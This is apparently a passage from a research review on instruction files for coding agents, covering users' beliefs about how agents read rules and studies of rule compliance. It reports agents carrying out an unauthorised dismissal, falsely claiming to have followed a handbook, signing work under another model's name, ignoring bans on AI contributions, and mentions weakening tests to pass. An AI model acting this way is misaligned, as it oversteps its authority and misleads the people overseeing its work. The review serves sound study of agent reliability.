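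How often people make such errors depends heavily on the scenario. McCall and colleagues asked 447 people online to write policies for smart homes, spot undesirable patterns in rules and correct faulty ones. More than 90% wrote an appropriate policy in some scenarios and nobody did in others, so a single success rate for "ordinary users" would mean little. Participants also did not always object to the patterns that checking tools flag as undesirable. A rule that looks wrong to an analyst may be what its author wants, so the analyst needs to know the author's purpose before calling it an error.

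Rule 2 is only six words long and has several gaps. It doesn't specify which tests to run, though the full set might take an hour and the relevant few only a minute. It makes no exception for a commit that only corrects a spelling mistake on the contact page. Most seriously, it leaves open what to do if the tests fail. The agent could stop and report the failure, repair the fault, commit anyway and mention the problem, or weaken the test until it passes, and each of these would satisfy the rule. If the failure comes from old code unrelated to the task, repairing it may also conflict with rule 4.

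### What a language model can repair, and what it can hide

None of these studies gave people's rules to a language model, so we can only infer how a model would handle the errors. The grammatical errors should mostly stop causing problems. A model can easily interpret "Owners can read Name" or "databsae", and it would take the rule about sunset to mean that the lights should come on when the owner gets home in the dark.

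A model can also fill a gap if it can find the missing information. If the shop's project defines a single test command, "the tests" almost certainly refers to that command. Rule 2 leaves out a fresh test run, but running one is standard practice among programmers, so an agent may well do it unprompted.

Guessing is riskier when the answer depends on what the owner wants. The agent can't learn from the code whether the owner would prefer a late fix or an untested one, or whether customers who asked to leave the mailing list still count as customers under rule 7. Its guess may be reasonable, but a wrong guess looks the same as a right one until somebody examines the result. The PERMIS editor made users define every term before they used it, which annoyed them but also warned them that something was missing. Users get no such warning when an agent decides what "customer data" covers without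 telling them.

This also makes trial and error less useful for debugging. With a trigger-action rule, the same trigger under the same conditions should produce the same action, so the author can learn a lot from one careful test. An agent, however, may resolve the same ambiguity differently on different days. The owner may also see rule 2 work for months only because the tests kept passing, without learning what the agent will do when they fail.

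Unlike the older systems, agents can ask what a rule means when its wording is ambiguous. Several participants in the PERMIS study compared the editor with a compiler, which translates a programmer's code and lists the errors it finds, and wanted equally useful feedback. Some participants used the menu-based view to find out which of their sentences had taken effect. An agent could give similar feedback by stating how it understands a rule before acting on it, but only if it recognises that the rule is ambiguous.

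The owner can also settle the questions in advance. A fuller version of rule 2 might read: "Before each commit, run `pnpm test` on exactly the code you are about to commit. If any test fails, do not commit. Tell me which test failed and wait." This names the tests, turns the event into a state and covers what to do if a test fails. It still makes no exception for the spelling mistake on the contact page, but the owner may accept that in exchange for a rule that is easy to check.

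## What users believe about how an agent reads their rules

Suppose the shop's agent commits code without running the tests, and the owner changes rule 2 to "ALWAYS run the tests before you commit". The edit adds no new information, so it makes sense only if the owner believes that capital letters make a model more likely to comply.

Users' beliefs about how an agent reads their rules shape what they write, and a wrong belief can leave them confident in a rule that does little. Most research on these beliefs concerns people who use chatbots or social media. A few interview studies have covered people who write instruction files, but those people were programmers.

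### Mental models and folk theories

A mental model is a person's picture of how a system behaves, which they use to predict it. It must let them work out, for example, what would happen if they turned a refrigerator's dial the other way, but it need not describe the machinery. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody has to understand a refrigerator's thermodynamics to use its controls.

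A folk theory is an informal, often incomplete explanation, shared among users, of why a system behaves as it does. It may cover things a mental model leaves out, such as the motives of the company behind the product. A shop owner who expects the agent to follow rules less closely late in a long session is using a mental model. If the owner also believes an online claim that the company makes its models do less work in the evenings to save money, that belief is a folk theory.

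Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027) observe in a workshop proposal, *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, that papers often use the two terms interchangeably. Papers also study mental models with methods as different as interviews, drawings and prediction tests, which makes their results hard to compare. Keeping the two apart is useful for instruction files because a false explanation can still lead someone to do the right thing.

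The classic example comes from *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (1986), for which Willett Kempton interviewed people in Michigan about their thermostats. Some correctly described the thermostat as a switch that turns the furnace on when the house is too cold and off when it is warm enough. Others thought it was a valve, like a car's accelerator, and that a higher setting would make the furnace produce heat faster. The valve theory is false for an ordinary furnace, and believers may turn the dial far up in a cold house, which doesn't warm it any faster. But the theory also correctly implies that turning the dial down at night saves fuel.

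In the same way, an owner might believe that agents get bored by long instruction files. Keeping the file short is sensible whether or not a model can be bored. Other false beliefs do harm. Sanchez and colleagues give the example of .gitignore, which lists files that a project's version history should leave out. A user who believes that a coding agent cannot read those files may inadvertently send sensitive data to an outside company. The shop's owner could make a similar mistake with rule 5, because keeping passwords out of commits does not keep them out of the text that the harness sends to the model.

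### When people can predict a system

Popowski and colleagues tested what makes a system predictable, using 1,250 people and 25 algorithms for ranking social media posts. Each participant saw a feed of political posts ranked by one of the algorithms, with no explanation of how it worked. They then predicted which of two new posts the same algorithm would rank higher.

The team theorised that people predict an algorithm's behaviour well only if the algorithm meets three conditions. It must use a concept people already know ("available"), its behaviour must amount to a single concept rather than a mixture ("compact"), and it must apply that concept as the person would ("aligned"). Accuracy was highest for algorithms that met all three conditions and close to chance for the rest. Technical complexity did not determine accuracy, since people could predict some rankings produced by large language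 models but could fail to predict even a simple count of certain words.

The three conditions help explain why some of the shop's rules are more predictable than others, although the experiment did not involve agents or rules. Running `npm publish` is a single familiar action, which the owner and the model will interpret in the same way. "Customer data" is familiar too, but the owner and the model may differ on whether it includes a test copy of the customer list. "Clean code" combines many ideas, including clear names, short functions and little duplication, and programmers weigh these differently.

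The owner also has fewer examples to learn from than the participants, who saw a whole ranked feed before making any predictions. The shop's agent may delete customer data only once a month. Even an owner who knows exactly what the model counts as customer data cannot be sure that it will ask before deleting any.

### How people instruct a chatbot

Research on how non-experts write instructions for language models goes back to *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023). Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues asked ten people to improve a cooking chatbot by writing plain-language instructions. The participants expected the chatbot to take instructions much as a person would. They tried changes as they thought of them, without systematic testing, and drew general conclusions from a single success or failure. The model was several generations older than today's, so the study is better evidence about people's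 habits than about which instructions work.

A newer study found less agreement among users. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 students use Microsoft's Copilot, a chatbot built into the Edge web browser. The students were about 25 on average and had used other conversational assistants but not Copilot. Each looked up the health benefits and drawbacks of a cooking ingredient and planned a weekend visit to a city, thinking aloud as they worked. The researchers then asked the students why they thought Copilot had given those answers.

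Almost every participant had a strategy for writing prompts, and the strategies often conflicted. Some gave as much detail as possible because they believed a detailed prompt produces a detailed answer. Others kept their prompts short, or split the task into several, because they believed Copilot would miss details in a long one. Some wrote to Copilot as they would to a person. They learned these methods mainly by trial and error, but also from friends and social media. Nobody mentioned guidance from the company that made Copilot.

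When Copilot failed to find what they wanted, participants often blamed their own wording and felt that a more specific or otherwise better prompt would have worked. Someone who thinks this way about an instruction file will rewrite a rule when the agent breaks it. That may be the right response, but the harness may also have failed to load the file, or the rule may need a built-in control instead of better wording.

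Participants also commonly believed that Copilot would give the same answer to the same question later, as long as its sources had not changed. A user who believed the same about rules would take one successful test as proof that a rule works, although the agent may act differently in the next run.

Users most often pictured Copilot as a search engine that summarises its results, which Seymour and colleagues call surprisingly close to how it works. They may have learned this from the product, which displayed messages such as "searching for vegetarian restaurants near Soho" while preparing an answer. Coding agents give similar clues when they list the files they open, but they usually don't show whether a particular rule affected a decision.

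The study is limited as evidence about rules because the students asked for information rather than writing standing instructions, and Copilot took no actions that could damage their work. Still, the students resemble ordinary users more than the developers whose files are on GitHub do. None of the 20 students asked Copilot how it had produced an answer, which suggests that few people would think to ask an agent how it understands a rule.

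### Briefing a colleague and briefing an AI

People who use AI heavily may write for it quite differently than for a person. For *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals, all early adopters of AI, to write two briefs for a long, open-ended project, one for a human colleague and one for an AI. The briefs for colleagues explained the goal and left room to explore (the compass), while those for the AI gave detailed steps meant to prevent any deviation (the railway tracks). The researchers trace the difference to four assumptions.

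| | Assumed about an AI | Assumed about a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Follows the letter of an instruction and misses its purpose | Reads between the lines |
| Initiative | Carries straight on unless something makes it stop | Works from motivation and a sense of ownership |
| Knowledge | Knows a vast amount but needs the right background material | Has the expertise they were hired for |
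| Capacity | Can take in almost unlimited material | Has limited time and attention |

One participant gave the AI everything in the colleague's brief, plus a note telling it to report daily on what it had learned, where it was stuck and what it would do next, and to get in touch whenever it was uncertain. The participant expected an AI to "just steamroll right ahead" and wanted a way to make it stop. Rule 7 in the shop's file has the same purpose.

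The participants wrote the briefs but never ran them, so their extra instructions show what they thought an AI needed, based on past experience, and some may have been unnecessary. The cooking study's participants were novices and this study's were enthusiasts, so comparing them doesn't establish that users have moved from treating AI as a person to treating it as a machine. One of the students using Copilot in 2026 still described it as a conversation with "a person in front of me".

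The assumption that an AI is literal-minded has some support. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) built *ZORO*, a tool that makes a coding agent give evidence that it followed each rule, and looked at the rules that agents still broke. Many of these rules were ambiguous or had loopholes, and agents tended to follow the literal text but miss the intended meaning. However, one participant's agent read a rule too broadly. The rule prohibited exposing personally identifiable information to users, and the agent left out the customer ID field because it took the ID for personal information. The participant fixed the problem by listing what did and did not count as personal information. A similar list would be a good way to clarify "customer data" in rule 7.

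### Four beliefs behind common habits

Some habits in instruction files suggest what users believe about how models read. This section covers four of these beliefs on which there is some evidence. Later sections examine what makes a rule effective.

Some users seem to believe that capitals give a rule more force. Rule files at one large technology company contain phrases such as "You **MUST**" and "STRICTLY FORBIDDEN". The nearest test, in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), compared milder and firmer wording but did not isolate capitals. It examined a chatbot that helps people reflect, whose instructions cautioned it against being overly agreeable. The chatbot validated the user in 84% of its turns in a study with a mild caution, and in 52% in another study with a firmer one. The firmer wording may have helped, but the participants and some of the other instructions also differed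 between the two studies.

**Repetition helps.** Ma and colleagues interviewed a programmer whose file said in several places that the agent should reach the database only through a particular layer of code. The agent still tried to call the database directly, so repetition doesn't guarantee compliance. It may have made violations less frequent, but nobody compared the result with a file that stated the rule only once.

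**Some users believe that telling an agent it is an expert makes it more skilled.** A student in the Copilot study had learned on social media to begin a request with "assume you're an expert". Instruction files contain similar lines. Cai and colleagues reproduce a template from a public collection that begins "You are an expert in TypeScript, React Native". Zheng and colleagues tested the idea on older models in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2024) and found that adding personas did not improve accuracy on factual questions. They did not test programming, and a role may still affect other things, such as tone.

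**A rule once written stays in force.** A rule can stop applying even if nobody deletes it, although Ma and colleagues themselves write that a rule, "once written, persists and compounds across future sessions". A typed request can override a rule, and the built-in instructions of one coding agent, quoted in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026), limit each AGENTS.md to its own folder and subfolders.

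Rules may also lose influence gradually. Cai and colleagues checked whether project contents complied with 160 rules before and after someone added or changed the rules. Average compliance was between 39% and 50% in the five commits before the change, 76% in the commit that made it, and about 65% four and five commits later. They suspect that rules become outdated and that a longer context weakens the model's attention. A simpler possibility is that developers write a rule and bring the code into line with it in the same commit. That would produce a temporary peak even if the agent's attention to the rule stayed constant.

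Some users doubt that an agent will retain their rules. One developer in the survey by Cai and colleagues includes a rule telling the agent to address the user by a specific title, to detect when it has lost part of its context. If the agent stops using the title, it may have lost more important instructions too.

### Can a file reveal its author's beliefs?

If the wording of a rule reflects what its writer believes, researchers could study what thousands of people think about agents without interviewing them. In *From Correctness to Collaboration*, Dong, Sampath and colleagues (2025) draw some conclusions of this kind from 91 rule files, collected from different projects at the technology company with the emphatic rules. Some rules set rigid limits on the agent, while others encouraged it to work out what the user wanted or to challenge a poor request. The researchers interpret this mixture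 as an "ongoing calibration of the user's mental model" of the agent as a tool or a partner.

Rule files are evidence of how users think an agent works only if users write what they think will change its behaviour, the words are their own, and a reader can work out their beliefs from the wording.

Users probably write most rules to change what the agent does. In the survey by Cai and colleagues, 48% of respondents said they added rules when the AI made mistakes. A rule added after a mistake is a guess about how to prevent the next one. But people may also read the instruction file. A description of the product may be there for new colleagues, and a sentence in capitals may be a reminder to the whole team after an argument about testing. Whoever wrote such a line may have no view about how a model will respond to it.

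The assumption that users choose their own words is much weaker. In a question that allowed several answers, 72% of the respondents said they generate rule files with AI and then refine them, 38% said they copy and adapt rules from templates or other projects, and only 35% said they write from scratch. If a model drafted "IMPORTANT: always run the tests", the emphasis reflects how the model tends to write more than how the user does. The user may have read and approved the line, or may equally have skimmed the draft and saved it.

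Jiang and Nam's count of duplicates showed that users often copy their directives to the model, the lines that would reveal most about what they believe. Dong and colleagues quote an example that forbids the agent to start its messages with "Great", "Certainly", "Okay" or "Sure". Almost the same sentence appears in the built-in instructions of Cline, an open-source coding agent. Whoever added it to the company's file probably copied it, directly or through a template, so the capitals are better evidence about Cline's developers than about that engineer's mental model.

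Team authorship also makes it harder to infer one user's beliefs from a file. Dong and colleagues collected one file per project, and a project can have several authors. A file that combines strict limits with invitations to use judgement might come from one engineer with a subtle view of agents, or from a cautious engineer and a trusting one who edited it at different times. The version history could help to distinguish these cases. The problem is smaller in the projects that Cai and colleagues studied, because about half of them had a single contributor.

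The same wording can express different beliefs, even when one person wrote every word. The owner who adds capitals to rule 2 may think that models respond to emphasis, or may simply be angry. The developer's titles for the user look like vanity to a reader who doesn't know their purpose.

A file may also describe the agent its author would like to have. Dong and colleagues conclude from the rules that users envision the agent as an active collaborator. They also interviewed 15 experienced engineers at the same company, who mostly spoke of today's AI as a tool. One would not yet trust it to think through a problem for the user. The interviews were about how AI agents compare with junior developers, and the engineers were not asked to explain their own files. Both results can be right if the files express hopes and the interviews express expectations, but someone who had only the files could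 easily mistake the hopes for expectations.

The researchers worked out their categories on 15 files and had a language model label the rest. When they checked a sample of 95 rules, 94% of the labels it assigned were correct, and it had assigned 91% of the labels it should have. This supports their main result, a list of the behaviours that engineers ask for. It cannot confirm a claim about mental models, because the check compared the language model's labels with the researchers' judgement, not with what the people who wrote the rules believed.

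Edits made by hand are better evidence of what users believe than finished files. If a file's history shows that its owner changed "run the tests" to "ALWAYS run the tests" an hour after a bad commit, the owner is unlikely to have copied the wording or got it from a teammate. The owner may still have added "ALWAYS" out of anger rather than a belief that it would affect the agent, and ruling that out requires talking to them.

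### Asking the authors

In 2025, Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues called for interviews and surveys to find out how useful developers find their files. Ma and colleagues have since come closest. Before building their tool, they interviewed ten programmers who had five to ten years of experience and regularly used rule files, and watched three programmers work with their own rules for two to three hours each.

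The programmers generally knew what rules they wanted and believed that the files helped, but they lacked a way to tell which rules were responsible. One said that rules files "definitely work", but also that it was difficult to know a good rule from a bad one. Another had noticed that when AGENTS.md became bloated, the agent started applying rules where they didn't belong. The programmers could say roughly what the agent would do, but had few ways to find out why. Ma and colleagues used the interviews to design their tool and do not claim that the findings apply to developers in general.

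They then asked 12 people with at least five years of coding experience to think aloud while using the tool on two programming tasks. Nine doubted at first that an agent would follow their rules, but became more confident when they saw evidence that it had. A finished instruction file would not show this change. Some then relaxed their checks. One participant stopped enforcing rules in the second task because the agent had followed them in the first, and another was willing to stop once a rule had passed, as long as a record of its use remained available. Confidence based on one or two successes resembles the hasty generalisation in the cooking study, though these participants at least had evidence about the particular rule.

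Simply asking people whether they understand their agent is less informative. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines how software practitioners decide what to let an agent do. Of 115 survey respondents, 73% believed they fully understood their agent's behaviour, but almost half of the 18 practitioners interviewed described partial understanding or none. One said, "I only understand the output of what it's giving me". The two groups were different people, but an interview also gives people more chance to notice what they cannot explain. Salerno and colleagues warn that people usually overestimate their own understanding.

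None of these studies asked people without programming experience to explain the standing rules they had written for an agent. A study could ask the shop's owner to think aloud while writing the file, so that the researcher knows which lines the owner composed, copied or accepted from a model. The researcher could then describe a situation, such as a test that fails because of old code unrelated to the task, and ask the owner to predict whether the agent will commit, repair the fault or stop. The owner could answer once for rule 2 as first written and once for the version with "ALWAYS". If the two predictions were the same, the capitals probably didn't reflect a belief about the model.

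Running the agent several times with each version would show whether the predictions were right. It would also make the study less dependent on the reasons people give in interviews, which they can invent on the spot. An owner who says that capitals "make it pay attention" may never have thought about it before, but a prediction about the next commit can be checked against what the agent does.

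## How often agents follow written rules

An agent complies when it follows a written rule, such as one to run the tests before each commit. Published compliance rates for coding agents range from 0% to more than 90%, partly because the agents and rules differ and partly because researchers count compliance differently.

### Three ways to count

Suppose the shop's agent works ten sessions in a month. In all ten, it installs packages with pnpm, as rule 1 requires. It also commits in all ten, but in two of them it skips the tests, which breaks rule 2. In a third session it deletes customer data without asking, which breaks rule 7. This example leaves out the other four rules.

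| Measure | What it counts | The shop's month |
|---|---|---|
| Per occasion | Of all the times a rule applied, how often the agent followed it | 18 of 21 (86%) |
| Per rule | Each rule's own rate, then the average of those rates | 100%, 80% and 0%, so 60% |
| All rules at once | Sessions in which the agent broke no rule | 7 of 10 (70%) |

All three figures are correct. The first depends mostly on rules that apply often, so the deletion barely affects it. The second weights every rule equally, whether it applied once or ten times. The third suits an owner for whom one breach spoils the whole job. None of them accounts for how much damage a breach does.

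### Twenty rules at 95%

The chance that an agent follows every rule in a file falls quickly as the file grows. If the agent follows each of *n* rules with probability *p*, and the breaches are independent, it follows all of them with probability *p*^*n*. For twenty rules at 95% each, that is 0.95^20, or about 36%. For seven rules it is 70%, and for 39, the number of instructions in the median file that Chakrabarti studied, it is 14%. To follow all twenty rules in 95% of sessions, the agent would have to follow each one 99.7% of the time.

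Independence means that breaking one rule makes the agent neither more nor less likely to break another. But real breaches often share a cause. If the harness fails to load the file, none of the rules in it can influence the agent. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well coding agents follow instructions, corrects for a milder version of this problem. An agent that never produces a required file can break every rule about that file, so the test counts only the most serious of these linked failures.

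If an agent follows each of twenty rules in 95% of sessions, and breaches of different rules are independent, about 36% of sessions will have no breach. Without independence, the share could be anywhere from 0% to 95%. It is 95% if all the breaches fall in the same 5% of sessions, and 0% if every session contains exactly one breach.

Some rules are also harder to follow than others. An agent that always follows nineteen rules and never follows the twentieth averages 95%, but it breaks a rule in every session where all twenty apply. Huang and colleagues found that the rules that are hard for one model are mostly hard for the others. For a typical model, the correlation between its pass rates on individual rules and the group's average was 0.80. Knowing which rules agents tend to break is therefore more useful to an owner than knowing an average.

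### A handbook of rules, all at once

*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) used the strictest of the three measures. It contains 65 office tasks set in ten fictional companies, covering finance, insurance, logistics, medical billing and staff matters. In each task the agent receives a short request, such as dealing with the day's unread email, along with the company's files and mock email, chat and calendar services. One of the files is a handbook of 20 to 124 pages based on real company policies. The team changed the handbook's rules for every task so that a model could not rely on having seen them before.

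Programs then check the result against an average of 12.7 criteria per task. About 72% of the criteria check that the agent did something required, and the rest check that it did nothing forbidden. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion.

In July 2026 the best configuration, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting, passed 36.2% of attempts. (This figure is unrelated to the 36% above.) A newer leaderboard, on the page for Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests, ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first with 52.3% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 second with 47.7%. These scores reflect the quality of the work as well as compliance, because an agent can also fail by, for example, leaving a required column out of a spreadsheet.

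The results also show that failures cluster, with some attempts missing several criteria together. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 21.9% of attempts under the strict standard and about 46% when the team allowed one missed criterion. GPT-5.5 rose from 21.5% to only about 32%. If each task had thirteen equally hard, independent criteria, both models would have risen to about 57%. Failures can cluster because some tasks are harder than others and because a single bad decision can break several rules.

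In one personnel task, the handbook said that only two named people could authorise an involuntary dismissal, but a vice-president who was not one of them emailed an order to dismiss an employee. GPT-5.5 carried out the order in every attempt that the team examined. It filed the ticket, revoked the employee's access, requested final pay, announced the departure in the company chat and updated the staff list. In one attempt, it first looked for authorisation from the two named people, found none and continued.

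In nearly every failed attempt, the agent also finished by confidently reporting that it had followed the handbook, so the shop's owner could not find out whether it had followed rule 7 just by asking it.

### Compliance in real projects

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules that real projects had written with the work that agents then did. In a benchmark, by contrast, researchers choose the tasks and often the rules. The study covers 621 versions of instruction files and 6,541 commits by GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and Codex, from 268 public repositories. It matches each commit to the version of the file in force at the time.

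A language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from the files. Most of them never reached the compliance test.

| Requirement | Instructions left |
|---|---|
| Extracted from the files | 14,902 |
| The file states the instruction directly | 10,324 |
| It describes something concrete to do | 8,726 |
| Following it leaves evidence in the changed files | 6,552 |
| The team obtained an acceptable checking program | 4,123 |
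| At least one commit touched a relevant type of file | 2,053 |

A language model wrote ten candidate checking programs for each instruction, along with ten pairs of invented commits. In each pair, one commit followed the instruction and the other broke it. The team accepted a program if it classified at least two pairs correctly and a second program gave the same results on most of those pairs. They then ran the accepted programs on the real commits, which produced 18,594 checks.

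The third requirement in the table matters most for rules that limit what an agent does. A commit doesn't show whether the agent ran the tests, published a package or asked before deleting data, so this method cannot check rules 2, 6 and 7 in the shop's file. Rule 3 would probably fail an earlier requirement, because "clean code" doesn't describe a concrete action. The method might be able to check rule 1, using the file that pnpm creates, and rule 5, if the program could recognise a password.

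Average compliance per rule was 59.8%, but few rules were near that average. For 54.4% of the rules, agents complied in every relevant commit. For 37.3% they complied in none, and for the remaining 8.3% they complied in some.

The small number of relevant commits per rule explains part of this pattern. Half of the rules had three or fewer, and 26.3% had just one, so the compliance rate for those could only be 0% or 100%. But among the 819 rules with at least five relevant commits, 86.2% were still at one extreme or the other. If agents had followed each rule at random 60% of the time, fewer than 9% of those rules would have been at an extreme.

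Compliance also varied with the subject of the rule.

| Subject | Rules checked | Average compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Building and running the program | 62 | 69.9% |
| How to write the code | 1,022 | 63.6% |
| Documentation | 340 | 60.2% |
| Security | 18 | 58.6% |
| Testing | 270 | 49.2% |
| Structure of the software | 40 | 38.2% |
| Development process | 50 | 34.0% |

When the team excluded rules with few commits, only one of these differences remained. Agents followed rules about how to write code more often than rules about testing. The low figure for development process rules, such as those on commit message format and branch names, may be real, but only seven of those rules had five or more relevant commits.

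Copilot followed 66.0% of its rules on average, Claude Code 52.2% and Codex 51.2%. The gap between Copilot and Claude Code also remained under the stricter test. It doesn't show that Copilot is better at following rules, because the three agents worked in different projects and under different rules.

### Errors that push both ways

The checking programs are the weakest part of the study. One researcher inspected 94 of them and found that 67 (71.3%) correctly tested what the instruction required. The most common mistake was to treat an example as a requirement. If a file said "give tests descriptive names, such as `checkout-total.test.js`", a faulty program might reject every other name. Such mistakes made agents look less compliant than they were.

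Other errors make agents look more compliant. Most of the accepted programs (62.3%) reported compliance when a commit contained nothing relevant to the rule. The team tried to exclude such commits but matched commits to rules by file type, so a rule about the payment page could count as followed in a commit that changed an unrelated page. The programs also checked the whole of each changed file, not just the agent's changes, so they could mark an agent as breaking a rule because of older code, or as following it because of someone else's work.

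The true rate of non-compliance could be higher or lower than the rate Voria and colleagues found, because lenient checking programs miss breaches and overly strict ones report breaches that didn't happen. They call their figure a minimum because lenient programs can only lower it, but they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that the net effect of the two errors is unknown.

Faulty checking programs could also have produced some of the split between rules that agents always follow and rules they never follow. A program that checks for the wrong file name makes it look as if agents never follow the rule, and one that approves every commit makes it look as if they always do. Looking only at rules with more commits doesn't fix this, because the program makes the same mistake each time. Agents probably do follow many rules consistently and ignore others consistently, but the 54.4% and 37.3% figures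 are rough.

The figures are also somewhat dated. The file versions come from the collection that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues published in 2025, so older models than those in the benchmarks here probably made many of the commits.

### Would the agent have done it anyway?

Even a perfect measurement of compliance would not show that the files had any effect, because Voria and colleagues never saw the same agents work without the rules. The shop's agent, for instance, might use pnpm without being steered by rule 1. The effect of a rule is a difference between two rates:

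effect = (how often the agent does it with the rule) − (how often it does it without the rule)

If the agent uses pnpm in 99% of sessions with rule 1 and 97% without it, the rule adds two percentage points. If the agent follows another rule in only 50% of sessions, but would have done the same thing in 5% without it, that rule adds 45 points.

Huang and colleagues tried to separate the effect of written rules from what agents do anyway. Their test has 60 coding tasks, each with several user messages and 25 to 35 rules. The rules appear in project files such as CLAUDE.md, the product's own instructions, tool descriptions and elsewhere. Twelve models did every task three times, and the researchers scored compliance with 256 different rules each time one applied. Overall compliance ranged from 72.1% (StepFun-3.5) to 85.9% (Claude Opus 4.7). Compliance with rules in project files was 79.1%.

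To find out what models do by default, the team ran tasks without the rule on nine models. If at least five behaved the same way, the team treated that behaviour as the default and recorded whether the rule matched or contradicted it. One rule that contradicted the default prohibited an extra piece of documentation, but two agents wrote it anyway.

All twelve models complied less often with rules that went against the default, at rates between 66.1% and 78.6%. On average, this was 5.8 points below their overall compliance. That understates the difference, because the overall figure includes these rules, which made up about half of all verdicts. Average compliance was roughly 72% for these rules and 84% for the rest, a gap of about 12 points.

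Some compliance is coincidence, but models followed these rules 72% of the time, even though most would have broken them if nobody had written them down. That is good evidence that written rules change what agents do.

However, it measures the effect only indirectly. For 44% of the verdicts on rules against the default, the label was based on the runs without the rule. For most of the others, the researchers decided the label themselves. A label also describes what most of the nine models did, and the model being scored may have had a different default.

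The scoring was also shaky. The language model GPT-5.2 contributed to 86.8% of the verdicts, and when Claude Opus 4.7 rejudged a sample, the two models agreed on only 62.1% of the 116 verdicts that could be compared. But the main finding doesn't depend entirely on the judge. For rules that a program could check without a language model, the gap between overall compliance and compliance against the default was larger, at 13.1 points.

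A model's compliance also varied when it repeated a task, typically by 15.6 points over three attempts, which is more than the difference between the best and worst models.

### Rules that agents cannot guess

Truong, Goh and colleagues (2026) show more clearly which rules need stating in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*. For their benchmark, SWE-CC, they collected 823 mandatory rules from the documentation of 12 open-source projects and wrote a program to check each one. They then asked four models, each in two harnesses, to fix 500 real faults and prepare the fixes as contributions to the projects.

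In one version of the test, the agent received the web address of the project's documentation and an instruction to look there first. In the other, it received a single file of the rules and an instruction to read it. The best combination of model and harness, DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenHands, followed 63.8% of the applicable rules in the first version and 71.2% in the second. Even when agents fixed the fault, they broke an average of 7.7 of the roughly 23 applicable rules in the first version.

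Agents that had to look for the rules seldom found them. They retrieved some of the text in only 12.6% of those runs, so most of their compliance must have come from habit or from imitating the surrounding code. Comparing the two versions therefore gives a rough idea of how much the written rules add. These are the averages for the four models in OpenHands:

| Subject of the rules | Agent had to find the rules | Agent received the rules |
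|---|---|---|
| Style of the code | 84.2% | 85.9% |
| Tests | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| Commits | 63.4% | 90.1% |
| Descriptions of contributions and releases | 39.6% | 58.9% |
| Use of AI in contributions | 20.6% | 30.7% |

Agents followed rules about code style most of the time, whether or not they had read them. Rules about commits made a large difference to what agents did, presumably because commit conventions differ between projects. Django requires an issue number in commit messages and Flask prohibits it, so no single habit is right for both. By the same logic, a team gains more from writing down a local choice, such as using pnpm, than from asking for clean code.

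Many of the programs only approximate their rule. For example, Django requires commit messages to use the past tense, and the program checks this by looking for words that end in "-ed" or appear on a list of irregular verbs. Two reviewers accepted 87.2% of the 150 programs they inspected. When Truong and colleagues counted only the 294 rules that a program can check exactly, compliance rates changed by less than five points, and the benefit of giving agents the rules grew.

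### Rules that tell an agent to stop

The lowest compliance rates come from a test of open-source projects' rules on AI contributions. Some projects ban these contributions, while others require disclosure, require certain checks or reserve some steps for a person. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested four agents on 106 issues from 49 projects with such rules. A refusal counted as compliance only if the agent gave the project's policy as its reason. Each range below runs from the worst agent to the best.

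| What the rule requires | Project left as it was | Rule quoted in AGENTS.md | After one message pointing out the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Disclose the use of AI | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Refuse, because the project bans AI contributions | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Leave a step to a person | 0% | No usable estimate | 0–33% |

The first row is another case of agents doing what a rule required without being steered by it. With the project left as it was, GPT-5.5 ran the required checks in 92% of runs, although agents opened the file containing the relevant rule in only 3.5% of such runs. Quoting the rule in AGENTS.md made no difference to GPT-5.5's rate and raised GPT-5.3-Codex's only from 4% to 8%. The paper's figures support its conclusion that putting a rule where the agent will read it helps with disclosure, but not its conclusion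 that this also helps with checks. Sending the agent a message after it had skipped the checks did help.

Disclosure had a further problem, because some agents gave a false name. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Pro sometimes signed their contributions as Claude.

Bans hardly worked. With the ban quoted in AGENTS.md, three of the agents never refused, and GPT-5.5 refused in three of thirty runs. Yang and colleagues suggest that training rewards agents for finishing tasks and never for stopping. Another possible reason is that the ban contradicted the user's request to fix an issue, and a model may reasonably put a direct request above a line in a project file. But that cannot explain why agents usually kept their contributions even after a message pointed out the ban and asked them to withdraw. GPT-5.5 never withdrew, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most compliant agent, did so in only seven of thirty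 cases.

The last row is the closest to the shop's rule 7, but it has the least evidence. Each agent had only nine or ten usable runs, and no successes in nine runs is consistent with a true success rate as high as one in three.

Agents can follow prohibitions. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, models broke prohibitions and upper limits 20.8% of the time, slightly less often than they broke rules that required an action or set a minimum (23.8%). A ban on AI contributions may be harder to follow because it rules out the work itself, whereas an agent can usually obey a prohibition like "never run `npm publish`" and still finish its work. Rule 7 can also prevent the agent from doing its work when the owner asks it to clear out old accounts and is not there to answer a question.

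### Why the percentages cannot be compared

| Study | Measure | How the rules reached the agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voria and colleagues | Per rule | The project's own instruction file | 59.8% on average |
| Huang and colleagues | Per occasion | Several routes, including project files | 72.1–85.9% |
| Truong and colleagues | Per occasion | Web address, or a single file | 63.8% or 71.2% at best |
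| Panavas and colleagues | All at once | A handbook among the work files | 36.2% at best, since overtaken by 52.3% |
| Yang and colleagues | Per occasion, one rule per run | Project documents left as they were | 0–92% |

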